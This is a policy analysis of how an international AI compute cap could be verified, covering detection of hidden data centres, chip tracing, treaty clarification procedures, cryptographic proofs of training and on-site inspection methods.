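Satellite imagery works well for finding large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

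Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. At about 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 0.1 MW the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in its own building would therefore probably escape this kind of search. But the 10 MW limit comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

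Images can also give a rough idea of a site's capacity. Epoch AI estimates the power of the computers in a building by counting the cooling units on it and the fans on each unit, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch concedes that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice its estimate, and that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Identifying a site's user is even harder. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

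Thermal images can show whether a site is busy. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. But bitcoin mining, answering customers' questions and training a model all produce heat, so heat alone doesn't show that a site is training one. Recordings of physical signals from the hardware can separate training from other work, as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) found in tests with 17 models, but someone has to make them during the run. An accuser who learns of a run from the finished model usually learns too late to make them. Old photographs may still show when a building went up, as they did in North Korea, but a thermal image from the right weeks may not exist.

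Electricity bills last longer. A training run at 4.5 MW for 90 days uses about 9.7 gigawatt-hours, at a nearly constant rate day and night. Most offices and shops use much less at night, so the pattern stands out, but cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and some factories have it too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The records also belong to utilities in the accused state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that spies might obtain grid data, but points out that a state could avoid this by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

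Hiding a data centre under the sea may be less practical than hiding it on land. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a large model at an undersea site with 100,000 H100s. At a depth of 35 metres, the heat would rarely be detectable from space, and a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the electrical transformers. But large training runs need frequent repairs. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Building the site would also require specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships, which satellites can track. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely.

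### Chip sales, contracts and informants

Sales records can link chips to companies that satellite images would not identify. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips would still be enough for about 300 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

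A record of who bought a chip does not show where it is now. The news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips that others first installed in data centres in countries where their sale was legal. After the chips passed inspection there, smugglers took the servers apart and shipped them to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the first stop was Southeast Asia and that the dealers made false customs declarations. Both articles rely on The Information's unnamed sources, so they count as one report. If it is right, the sales records and the first inspection would both have placed the chips in the wrong country.

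If a developer rents its chips, the contract and bill would show the customer, the number of chips and the dates. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. Without such a rule, an outsider might never notice the payment, because a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $14 million at the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, but note that buyers could use shell companies.

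An informant may be the only source who can say directly which team trained a model and in which building. The American securities regulator already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. An employee in a country that is hiding a training run would face much greater danger than these whistleblowers, and the state might cut off contact with the outside world. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews with staff.

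Nobody has measured how often these methods would work. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A lower cap adds candidate sites, and it also makes informants scarcer because smaller runs need fewer people.

### Several sites and several countries

The calculation so far assumes one data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better distributed training methods to let many data centres act as one. This is partly why they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret sites. They warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a state breaking an agreement would have a reason to split up its training run.

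Ten sites could split a run of 10^25 FLOP equally, each using about 320 chips and 0.45 MW. Each site would be far too small for Clymer's classifier. Inspectors who reached one of them would find evidence of only 10^24 FLOP, which would be lawful on its own under a cap of 10^25. To prove a breach, they would need records showing that the site had exchanged updates with the other nine. The constant exchange of data could slow the run and might attract attention, but neither problem rules the method out.

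Rented foreign capacity also raises a legal problem. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report about 36,000 Blackwell chips being installed in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance to use. Even if they ran only at the H100 speed assumed above, these chips could carry out eleven runs of 10^25 FLOP at once. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) mentions overseas data centres as one way Chinese companies can get access to restricted chips.

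If a Chinese company trained an over-cap model in Malaysia, an inspection in China might find offices and copies of the weights, but not the machines that trained it. The accuser would need Malaysia to admit inspectors, and Malaysia would have no duty to do so if it had not joined the agreement. An agreement could partly solve this problem by requiring each member to declare its companies' training runs abroad. China would then be accountable for failing to declare the run, even if Malaysia refused to admit inspectors.

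The place where a model was released is even weaker evidence of where it was trained, because weights are easy to copy. A company can upload them from another country within hours, and a thief or customer could publish them from a third country.

### Requests that name a developer or several sites

An agreement could let a state request an inspection before it has found the right building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that inspectors might visit all aluminium smelters, because smelters use about as much power as large data centres and a state might secretly convert one.

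Naming more sites improves the chance of including the right one, but also adds needless searches. Suppose the claims about the cap, the declaration and the country are each 80% likely if the earlier ones are true, so all three hold with a probability of about 51%. If five sites are equally likely, each has about a 10% chance of being the right one. This is below the 20% threshold in the earlier example, where missing a violation did four times as much harm as a needless inspection. Searching all five would not help, because the harm from needless searches would grow along with the chance of success. With two sites, each has a 26% chance, and searching both is worthwhile. With three, searching is worthwhile only if inspectors visit one site at a time and stop when they find the run, but that would give the developer time to clear the remaining sites.

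Negotiators would also have to define a site. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. Under a definition like this, a single inspection could cover a campus, but not all the sites of a training run split between distant cities.

If the accuser named the developer instead of a data centre, it would not have to show where the model was trained. In the same example, this raises the probability that its case is right from 41% to 51%. Wasil and colleagues' methods include inspections of AI developers, with interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention's phrase "any facility or location" is broad enough to cover a head office, so an AI agreement that copied it might not need a separate rule for offices. But a head office may hold plans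 and code for every model the company is working on, so a rival government would have more to gain from an abusive request.

Under a narrower version, the developer would state where it trained the model, and inspectors would visit only that place. The accuser would have to identify the developer but not the building. If the developer named a data centre that was too small for the estimated run or had the wrong type of chip, the chip traces and the compute calculation would give inspectors grounds to challenge its answer.

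## How an accused developer can answer a compute finding

An accused state usually gets a chance to reply before anyone decides that it broke a treaty. In a dispute over a forensic compute estimate, the government would receive the questions but would need the developer's help to answer most of them. A good reply could make an inspection unnecessary, but the time allowed for it could also let the developer destroy evidence.

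### Clarification procedures in existing treaties

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another state's direct questions. The answer must also explain how the information provided resolves the concern, so a bare denial is not enough. If the questions go through the Executive Council, the Council has 24 hours to forward them and another 24 hours to pass on the answer, so the first round can take 12 days.

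If the accuser finds the answer inadequate, it can ask the Council to obtain further clarification. The Council may then have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available information and report the facts. After that, the accuser can request a special session of the Council, and both states may take part even if they are not Council members. It can also request a special session of the full Conference if its doubts are urgent or remain after 60 days.

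The expert group would be the most useful of these steps in a compute dispute because it could compare the accuser's estimate with the developer's reply. But Article IX gives the group no power to demand records. The article also lets a state ask the Council to clear up a suspicion about itself. A government could use a similar right if an exaggerated compute estimate for a local company's model was spreading online.

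The CTBT allows much less time. A state would have 48 hours to answer a direct question, and an exchange through the treaty's council would take at most 96 hours. Chalmers and Wingo report that India, Israel and Pakistan were among the states that wanted clarification to be compulsory before the council considered an inspection. Others feared that this would delay inspectors while the physical traces of a test faded. The final text says only that states should try to clarify matters first "whenever possible". Officials preparing for the treaty began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002, but shelved them a year later.

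The IAEA must consult a state before a special inspection, but the consultation has no time limit. Its exchanges with North Korea lasted months.

### The questions to Russia about Navalny

In 2021, after the OPCW had found Novichok in Navalny's samples, 45 states used Article IX to ask Russia what it had done about the incident, what it had concluded, what it would do next, and how it planned to cooperate with the OPCW, including on a visit by OPCW experts. They did not ask whether the Russian state had carried out the attack, although several had said publicly that it had.

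Russia called the suspicions "far-fetched" and questioned whether Navalny had been poisoned with Novichok. It also circulated confidential correspondence with Germany, France, Sweden and the OPCW, and asked its own questions about Navalny's treatment in Germany. Four of the accusing states answered those questions. According to Chalmers and Wingo, the two sides were still exchanging statements in 2024, with no sign of a resolution.

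In October 2023 Germany and six other states asked Russia a more direct question, whether it had used riot control agents, such as tear gas, in combat in Ukraine. Russia said it had not and sent Germany questions in return. Both exchanges met the formal requirement to reply, but neither produced records that an outsider could use to check the answer.

Private exchanges have sometimes worked better. Britain said in 2003 that it had resolved some of its concerns about other members' chemical declarations through confidential talks. Some states had corrected their declarations or invited British officials to visit a site. In other cases, Britain concluded that complete assurance was impossible because accurate information about past activities no longer existed.

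Records can also persuade most observers without formally clearing the accused. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of violating the Biological Weapons Convention by spraying a crop pest from an aircraft. The United States produced the aircraft's flight manifest and specifications to show that its herbicide tanks would have been full of fuel. The consultation that followed reached no definitive conclusion, but North Korea was the only state to submit a finding that the United States had broken the convention.

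The first questions about an AI model should be requests for specific records, such as those showing the number of training tokens, the chips used, and the dates and location of the training.

### Five answers and the records behind them

The developer's simplest answer is that the estimate is too high. To support this, it could disclose its parameter and token counts, chip logs and electricity use. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use energy data to estimate the compute independently and compare the result with the developer's figures.

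For example, suppose an analyst estimates 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer says the true figure is 3 × 10^25. On 16,384 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed and 1.4 kilowatts each, the smaller run would take 53 days and use about 29 gigawatt-hours. The larger one would take 318 days and use about 175 gigawatt-hours. A utility's meter readings could distinguish the two if the site did little other work. A cloud provider's billing records would also put an upper limit on the size of the run, but the records would be less convincing if the provider and the developer belonged to the same company.

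A developer might instead say that it built the model on another company's model. If so, its first checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) should match the other company's published weights, and inspectors could compare the two files. If the developer distilled the model, meaning it trained the model on a teacher model's outputs, a compute estimate based on performance can be too high. The developer would then need to show those outputs and where it got them. Inspectors could give the teacher some of the same prompts and compare the results.

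This answer is open to abuse. Shavit warns that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. As a safeguard, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short seed. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent developers from fine-tuning other companies' models, so an agreement would also need to accept published or declared models as starting points.

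The developer could also say that it declared the run under another name. This would be easy to check if the declaration included a hash of the finished weights. A matching hash would show that the declared weights and the examined weights were the same, though not that the declared compute was correct. If the developer had fine-tuned the model since the declaration, the hashes would differ, and the developer would need the checkpoints that connect the two versions.

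The developer may say that the run predates the agreement. File dates are poor evidence of this because anyone can change them. A hash of the weights that an independent party received before the agreement took effect would be much better, since it proves the weights already existed. Old cloud invoices would help too. If the model's outputs include facts about later events, some training happened after the agreement took effect, but this might have been only a little fine-tuning.

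Finally, the developer might say that the training took place in another country. Contracts, invoices and the data centre's own logs could support this, and the host government could confirm them. But this defence might reveal a different violation if the agreement required states to declare their companies' training runs abroad.

### Checking a training record by repeating parts of it

The fullest record of a run is a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors could not realistically repeat a whole run of 10^25 FLOP, but they could repeat short stretches. In a method called proof-of-learning, which Shavit builds on, they load a checkpoint W_i, train for k steps on the recorded data, and compare their result W′_(i+k) with the developer's next checkpoint. They accept the stretch if

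‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

Here ε is a small tolerance. It is needed because chips often add numbers in a different order each time, so rounding makes even honest reruns differ slightly.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculate how many stretches inspectors need to check. If a developer fabricated a share s of the stretches, m random checks find at least one of them with a probability of at least

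1 − (1 − s)^m

If the developer fabricated 10% of the stretches, inspectors who check 29 of them have a 95% chance of catching the fabrication. If it fabricated 1%, they need to check 299 for the same chance. The developer must commit to its checkpoints before it learns which ones inspectors will choose.

The method worked well in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but their largest model had only 500,000 parameters and their smallest 100,000. Llama 3.1 405B is about 800,000 times larger than the largest. Their full procedure, which also compares the run's statistics with those of a run by the verifier, took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, so an inspectorate that used it on a run above the cap would have to carry out its own run above the cap. Repeating selected stretches of the run took far less compute and accounted for most of the accuracy.

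A dishonest developer could also join parts of two real runs. If the record had 1,000 stretches and only the one at the join was false, 29 random checks would find it less than 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little compute on every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They also describe an attack in which the training code copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors could repeat that stretch perfectly without learning how much compute had produced the weights, so they need to check the code as well.

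### Evidence that chips record during a run

Transcripts are more convincing if the developer cannot rewrite them later. Shavit proposes that built-in software on AI chips save part of the weights in the chips' memory at random moments and store a hash of each copy. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to provide a transcript that explains each saved copy. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to sample about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. The calculation assumes that the run went on to at least twice that size.

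*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor in with each AI chip to issue signed receipts for the operations behind each intermediate result. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give the model's total training compute, and the developer could prove that this total was below the cap without revealing the exact figure. The processors' response times to a trusted machine could also show roughly where they were. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. One unsolved problem is that a developer could bring in compute from elsewhere by disguising it as training data.

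A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without disclosing the data behind it, would reveal even less. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang outline a system for this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and model design before training, and more hashes at every training step. Devices on the network independently record the traffic between machines. An auditor picks steps at random and asks for proof that the developer carried them out as promised. A running total of compute in these proofs would show whether the run stayed below the cap.

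They estimated in June 2026 that a usable prototype would take about 36 months and add roughly 2% to 10% to training costs. The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or runs across several data centres, so it excludes many of the models that would most need checking under an agreement. They list 13 open problems and think the riskiest is proving the backward step of training for a model with at least a million parameters.

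*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove facts about the finished model, such as how well it predicts a chosen set of texts, rather than about the training process. Generating proofs for the operations the paper covered took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. A developer could use this method to give analysts a reliable loss figure without handing over the weights, but it would not prove how much compute the training took.

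| Method | What it needs during training | Readiness in 2026 | Use for a run without advance preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial re-running | Saved checkpoints and ordered data | Tested on very small models | Possible if the developer kept them, but easier to fake |
| Stored weight snapshots | Logging software on the chips | Proposal | None |
| Hardware receipts | Sealed processors beside the chips | Proposal | None |
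| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Published hashes and network devices | Design with open problems | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof about the finished model | Nothing | Tested on parts of models with up to 13 billion parameters | Possible, but does not measure training compute |

For a run that has already happened, a developer would have to rely mostly on ordinary business records and whatever checkpoints it kept. A company that denies training the model has a harder task, because it must account for what its chips were doing instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest combining several kinds of evidence, such as repeating parts of declared work and showing that some chips had connections too slow for a large run.

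The company would need to account for only part of its chip time. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP in that period, the company would have to account for at least 68% of the chip time. If a secret run could have reached 60% of peak speed, that share would rise to about 79%.

### Who has to prove what

An accused developer could cite *Pulp Mills*, in which the International Court of Justice left the burden of proof on Argentina, the state that brought the case. But once an inspection is under way, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspected state to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance. That duty concerns effort and access, and failing to prove innocence is not itself a violation.

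Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal as a procedural violation, so no one would have to guess the reason for it. Missing records differ from a refusal because an honest developer may have deleted them before anyone asked for them.

Missing records are stronger evidence of guilt when the developer had a duty to keep them. Suppose an accuser is 41% sure that a developer is guilty, and a guilty developer would fail to produce adequate records 80% of the time. If honest developers would fail 40% of the time, a failure raises the probability of guilt only to 58%. If a record-keeping rule reduced the honest developers' failure rate to 5%, the same failure would raise the probability to 92%.

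It would be fair to make the accuser present a plausible estimate first and then require the developer to produce the records the agreement required it to keep. Failure to produce them would support an inspection, but it should count for much less if the run predates the record-keeping rule.

Keeping such records need not be expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights at about 810 gigabytes. Saving one copy a day for 54 days would take about 44 terabytes, although repeating the training would also require other saved data.

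### Protecting trade secrets

A training transcript would be extremely valuable to a competitor because it contains the weights, the data and the methods. Shavit therefore suggests that the developer hand over only hashes of the files at first. The developer would later load the files onto a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have checked and disconnected from the outside world. Inspectors would run their tests there and learn whether the transcript passed, without seeing the files.

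The two sides would have to build this cluster before a dispute. It would also need suitable chips, because repeating a run on different hardware can give different results. If a simple pass-or-fail result left doubts, Baker and colleagues would let the tests reveal more information and later let approved people examine the code.

Some training data, such as medical records, is also private, and privacy law may limit how long a developer can keep it. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting this data and storing it in its owner's country, or letting large data owners keep their own copies and supply them on request. An agreement would need separate rules for the correspondence itself, as Russia's release of private letters in the Navalny exchange shows.

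### Time to reply and time to destroy evidence

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accuser can request a challenge inspection without waiting for a reply, and Britain said in 2003 that it would do so if its concerns were serious and urgent enough. An AI agreement should keep this rule, because someone can delete checkpoints and chip logs in minutes. Other evidence is less urgent to collect, since published weights will still be available after ten days, and a utility's meter readings and a cloud provider's invoices should be too.

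A long deadline also leaves time for forgery. In ten days, 16,384 H100s at 40% of peak speed can perform about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a substantial decoy model below a cap of 10^25. In 48 hours, they can perform only about 1.1 × 10^24. A decoy would not help much if the accuser had the real model's weights, since a false transcript would have to end with those weights. But if the accuser had only used the model through an interface, the developer could replace it with the decoy and provide a genuine record of the decoy's training.

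An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to preserve evidence before it has to explain the finding. The developer would submit hashes of its checkpoints, logs and data within 24 hours of the first question, and would then have ten days to answer. The hashes would not reveal any secrets, but the developer could no longer alter a listed file without detection, and it would have to account for any that went missing. It could still leave incriminating files off the list, so inspectors would need to compare the list with records from outside the company.

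In an emergency, Baker and colleagues would allow a demand that the accused party switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. A shutdown would stop a continuing violation and the training of a decoy, but not the deletion of files. At $2 an hour per chip, idling 16,384 chips for ten days would cost about $7.9 million, before counting any lost customers, so a single disputed estimate would rarely justify it.

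## What inspectors can establish on site

By the time a forensic estimate has led to an inspection, the training run is probably over and the chips are doing other work. What inspectors can still learn depends largely on how soon they get inside and which records have survived.

### From notice to final report

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets a timetable for challenge inspections, starting with at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry, usually an airport. The table gives the latest time for each later step at a site the inspected state has not declared.

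| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| State starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| State accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after it reaches the point of entry |
| Any dispute over the perimeter ends | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
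| Team gets access inside | 108 hours after it reaches the point of entry |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after it starts, unless the state agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to base |
| Draft final report goes to the inspected state | 20 days after the inspection |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

With the shortest notice, these limits add up to the 120-hour delay that Asada calculated. Inspectors would then have three and a half days to work.

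Inspectors can enter a declared site much sooner. If the requested perimeter fits within the declared one, the state must bring the team there within 24 hours of its arrival in the country. At most declared sites the briefing before access may last no more than three hours, so with the shortest notice allowed, inspectors could be inside 39 hours after the state is notified. An AI agreement could copy this shortcut for registered data centres. But the longest delay would then apply to unregistered sites, where a state is most likely to be hiding something.

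The delay allows time to negotiate the perimeter. A state that rejects the requested perimeter must propose one that includes the whole requested area, so it cannot use the negotiation to leave out a building.

While they wait at the perimeter, inspectors may film the exits, log traffic and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. They may also use monitoring instruments and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site.

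These rules suit chemical weapons, because reactor vessels and drums are hard to carry away unnoticed. They would do little to stop someone removing training records. The 44 terabytes of daily checkpoints in the earlier example would take about an hour to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and an employee could carry the finished weights out in a bag. An AI agreement would therefore need to cover network connections as well as gates, perhaps by requiring the host to preserve traffic logs from the moment it receives notice of the inspection.

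The accuser may also send an observer, who can advise the team, follow its findings and talk to the accuser's embassy throughout. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. At a data centre, the natural choice of observer would be an engineer who understands large training runs, whom the inspected state might reasonably see as a spy.

### Managed access

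Once the team is at the site, it negotiates with the host over what it may see. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to constitutional limits on searches and its right to protect national security. It may not use these exceptions to hide a violation.

The annex lists some protections a host can use. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain areas. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether relevant chemicals are present. Inspectors might choose a given number of buildings or rooms at random, so the host does not have to open them all.

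If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the concern in another way. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

It would be a mistake for an AI agreement to copy the chemical inspection rules on what a host may conceal. Computers at a chemical plant are usually incidental to the suspected violation, but at a data centre they are what inspectors came to examine. A host could cover its servers and log off its systems, as those rules allow, and hide most of the evidence.

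The rule on samples would adapt better. An approved program could search the job records and report only whether any job exceeded the compute cap.

Inspecting randomly chosen racks could also work while a suspicious job is running. Suppose a run uses 3,200 H100 chips, with 32 in each rack, in a building with 1,000 racks. The run occupies 100 racks, so inspectors who choose 22 at random have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If the same run occupied 1.6% of the racks at a much larger site, they would need to choose about 140 for the same chance. They would also need a way to recognise the job when they reached one of its racks.

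### What trial inspections tested

Britain began testing challenge inspections while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 1989 the minister William Waldegrave presented work on trial inspections at British military facilities to the negotiators in Geneva, and said that, as far as the government knew, Britain was the first country to do such work (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1989). The trials at government sites tested whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security (Hansard, 1990). The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) reports the results.

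Britain and Germany then reported on two joint trials, and Britain tested inspections at civil chemical plants, according to CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. Spain submitted a report on its own trial in June 1992, according to Conference on Disarmament records.

In the proceedings that Tucker edited, John Walker of the Foreign Office presented lessons from the British trials. One was that owners could allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if they prepared carefully. Walker advised hosts to look up answers they did not know instead of guessing, and to be open where they had nothing to protect. But when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that someone was steering them.

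Walker recommended that inspectors choose priorities early, follow paper trails, ask about anomalies and check the host's claims against other evidence. Paperwork the host already kept under domestic law could help both sides. He also warned inspectors not to let their equipment become the focus of the mission.

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials. All the trials used teams of roughly ten people, so they showed little about the logistics of inspecting a large site. Tucker's workshop therefore discussed a fictional inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex by 30 inspectors. In the scenario, two airlines flew to the country daily with ten free seats each, and no charter or military aircraft was available, so moving the team would have taken two days.

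The OPCW has practised with larger teams. Its sixth field exercise, in Thailand from 31 October to 4 November 2011, was planned for 25 inspectors, according to RYT9, a Thai news site. Earlier exercises took place in Brazil, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised reconnaissance, sampling and the secure handling of evidence in Slovakia, with real chemical agents present.

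Travel could still cause delays. The OPCW reported that by the end of that month, only 51 of the 193 member states had given it permanent clearance numbers for non-scheduled flights, and 20 had not provided usable visa information. It also warned that its usual seven-year limit on inspectors' employment made it harder to keep the skills it needed. An AI inspectorate would face a similar problem if its engineers could earn far more at the companies they inspected.

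The organisation preparing for the CTBT held a much larger exercise near the Dead Sea in Jordan in November and December 2014. For about five weeks, its teams searched part of a fictional country for simulated signs of a nuclear explosion. They had about 150 tonnes of equipment and used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows. Preparation took about four years, whereas in a real case the team would have to arrive within six days of an inspection request.

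These trials are good evidence that inspectors can enter sensitive places without exposing every secret. But because the hosts were cooperating and had no real violation to hide, the trials can't reliably show how often inspectors would catch a determined cheat.

No government appears to have published a trial inspection of a data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes such trials as a late step towards an international AI agency. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that the remote monitoring had been tampered with. This would protect trade secrets, but it would not work at a secret site, where no monitoring would be in place.

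### What a data centre shows during a visit

Inspectors can count the chips and identify their type without reading any of the developer's code. The number and type of chips put an upper limit on how much training the site could have done. For example, 500 H100s running at 60% of peak speed for a full year would complete about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A site that had never held more chips than that could not have completed a run of 10^25 FLOP by itself within a year.

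The host might have removed chips before the team arrived, but the electrical supply and cooling are harder to remove. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a supply of 0.7 megawatts could support only about 500 H100s. Serial numbers and delivery records could show whether the chips on site are the ones that were there during the suspected run.

Cabling is evidence of whether chips could work together on a large training run, which needs fast connections because the chips constantly exchange updates. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could allow groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast internal links but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could run a model that answers customers' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run. If inspectors found only slow links between groups, that would count against the accusation, though the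 host could have changed the cables during the five-day wait.

| Evidence | What inspectors could learn | Main weakness after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electrical supply | The most training the site could do | Chips may have moved |
| Cabling | Whether many chips could train one model | The host may have replaced cables |
| Power readings from chips | Roughly how much computing a current job does | No readings exist for earlier jobs unless someone saved them |
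| Job records | Who used which chips, and when | The operator can alter them |
| Stored checkpoints | Whether the suspected model trained there | The operator can delete or move them |
| Electricity bills | The most computing the whole site could have done | They do not identify the job |
| Interviews | What staff did and where | Staff may fear punishment |

### Estimating FLOP from power readings

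Inspectors could measure a job that was still running even if the developer kept the code secret. Chips use more energy when they perform more operations, so a simple estimate is

C ≈ (E − P₀t) / e

Here E is the energy the chips use above their idle level, P₀ is the fixed extra power they draw during any job, t is the job's length and e is the energy per operation. Inspectors first run jobs with known operation counts on the same type of chip to find P₀ and e.

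One researcher tested this approach in two experiments in 2026. The first used an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer, and also measured how busy its memory was. The researcher repeatedly calibrated the method on 14 of 21 artificial training jobs and tested it on the other seven. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the repetitions at least one job had an error above 10%.

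The second experiment used two linked Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip, and 88 job designs. An estimate based on power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding readings of memory activity and traffic between the chips raised the error to 15.1%, but a small neural network that used all three kinds of reading reduced it to 10.4%.

The researcher then designed jobs to mislead the estimator, as a cheating developer might. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a run at 1.7 times the cap would appear to be at the cap. These estimates are still far more precise than those from a finished model, which could be wrong by a factor of 3 to 5.5 in the earlier examples.

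However, the comparison makes the hardware method look more reliable than it would be in a real inspection. Real runs use thousands of newer chips, and a state would have more time to develop evasions than one researcher did. The power readings also came from sensors built into the chips, and a host might tamper with those sensors. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify what chips are doing from power use alone if a state was trying to deceive inspectors, though temporary access to the code could help.

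Timing is a bigger problem for a challenge inspection. The formula requires the energy used over the whole job, and an 84-hour inspection would cover less than 4% of a 90-day run. If the run was still going, inspectors could measure its current rate of energy use and combine it with the operator's records of when the run began. If the run had ended, inspectors would have energy readings only if someone had saved them, because the chips would not retain any.

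Inspectors could still measure how much energy the chips use per operation, then use old electricity bills to estimate how much computation the building could have done. At 1.4 kilowatts for 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, each operation takes about 3.5 × 10^-12 joules. If the building used 2 gigawatt-hours over the suspected period, its chips could have performed only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP there would be very unlikely. A bill for 10 gigawatt-hours would be consistent with the run but wouldn't prove it happened, because ordinary customer traffic might explain the electricity use just as well.

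### Reconstructing a finished run

Inspectors would naturally start with the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. Its records should show who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. An operator could edit these records, so inspectors should compare them with records from other departments and companies, as Walker recommended for chemical sites.

Repair records could be especially useful for checking whether chips were in use. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training run, 3,200 chips would have about 136 unexpected interruptions in 90 days. Many would lead to a repair ticket, a call to a supplier or an order for a part. If the scheduler's logs listed the chips as idle while technicians kept replacing failed ones, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the chips had been doing.

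Stored checkpoints could be the strongest evidence that a model was trained at the site. A series of earlier checkpoints leading to the finished weights would be much better evidence than the finished weights alone, which a data centre that only served customers would also have. Training checkpoints often also contain the optimiser's state, a set of running averages needed to continue training but not to run the model. Someone could still have copied the files from another site, so inspectors would need to match the files' dates to the site's job records and electricity use.

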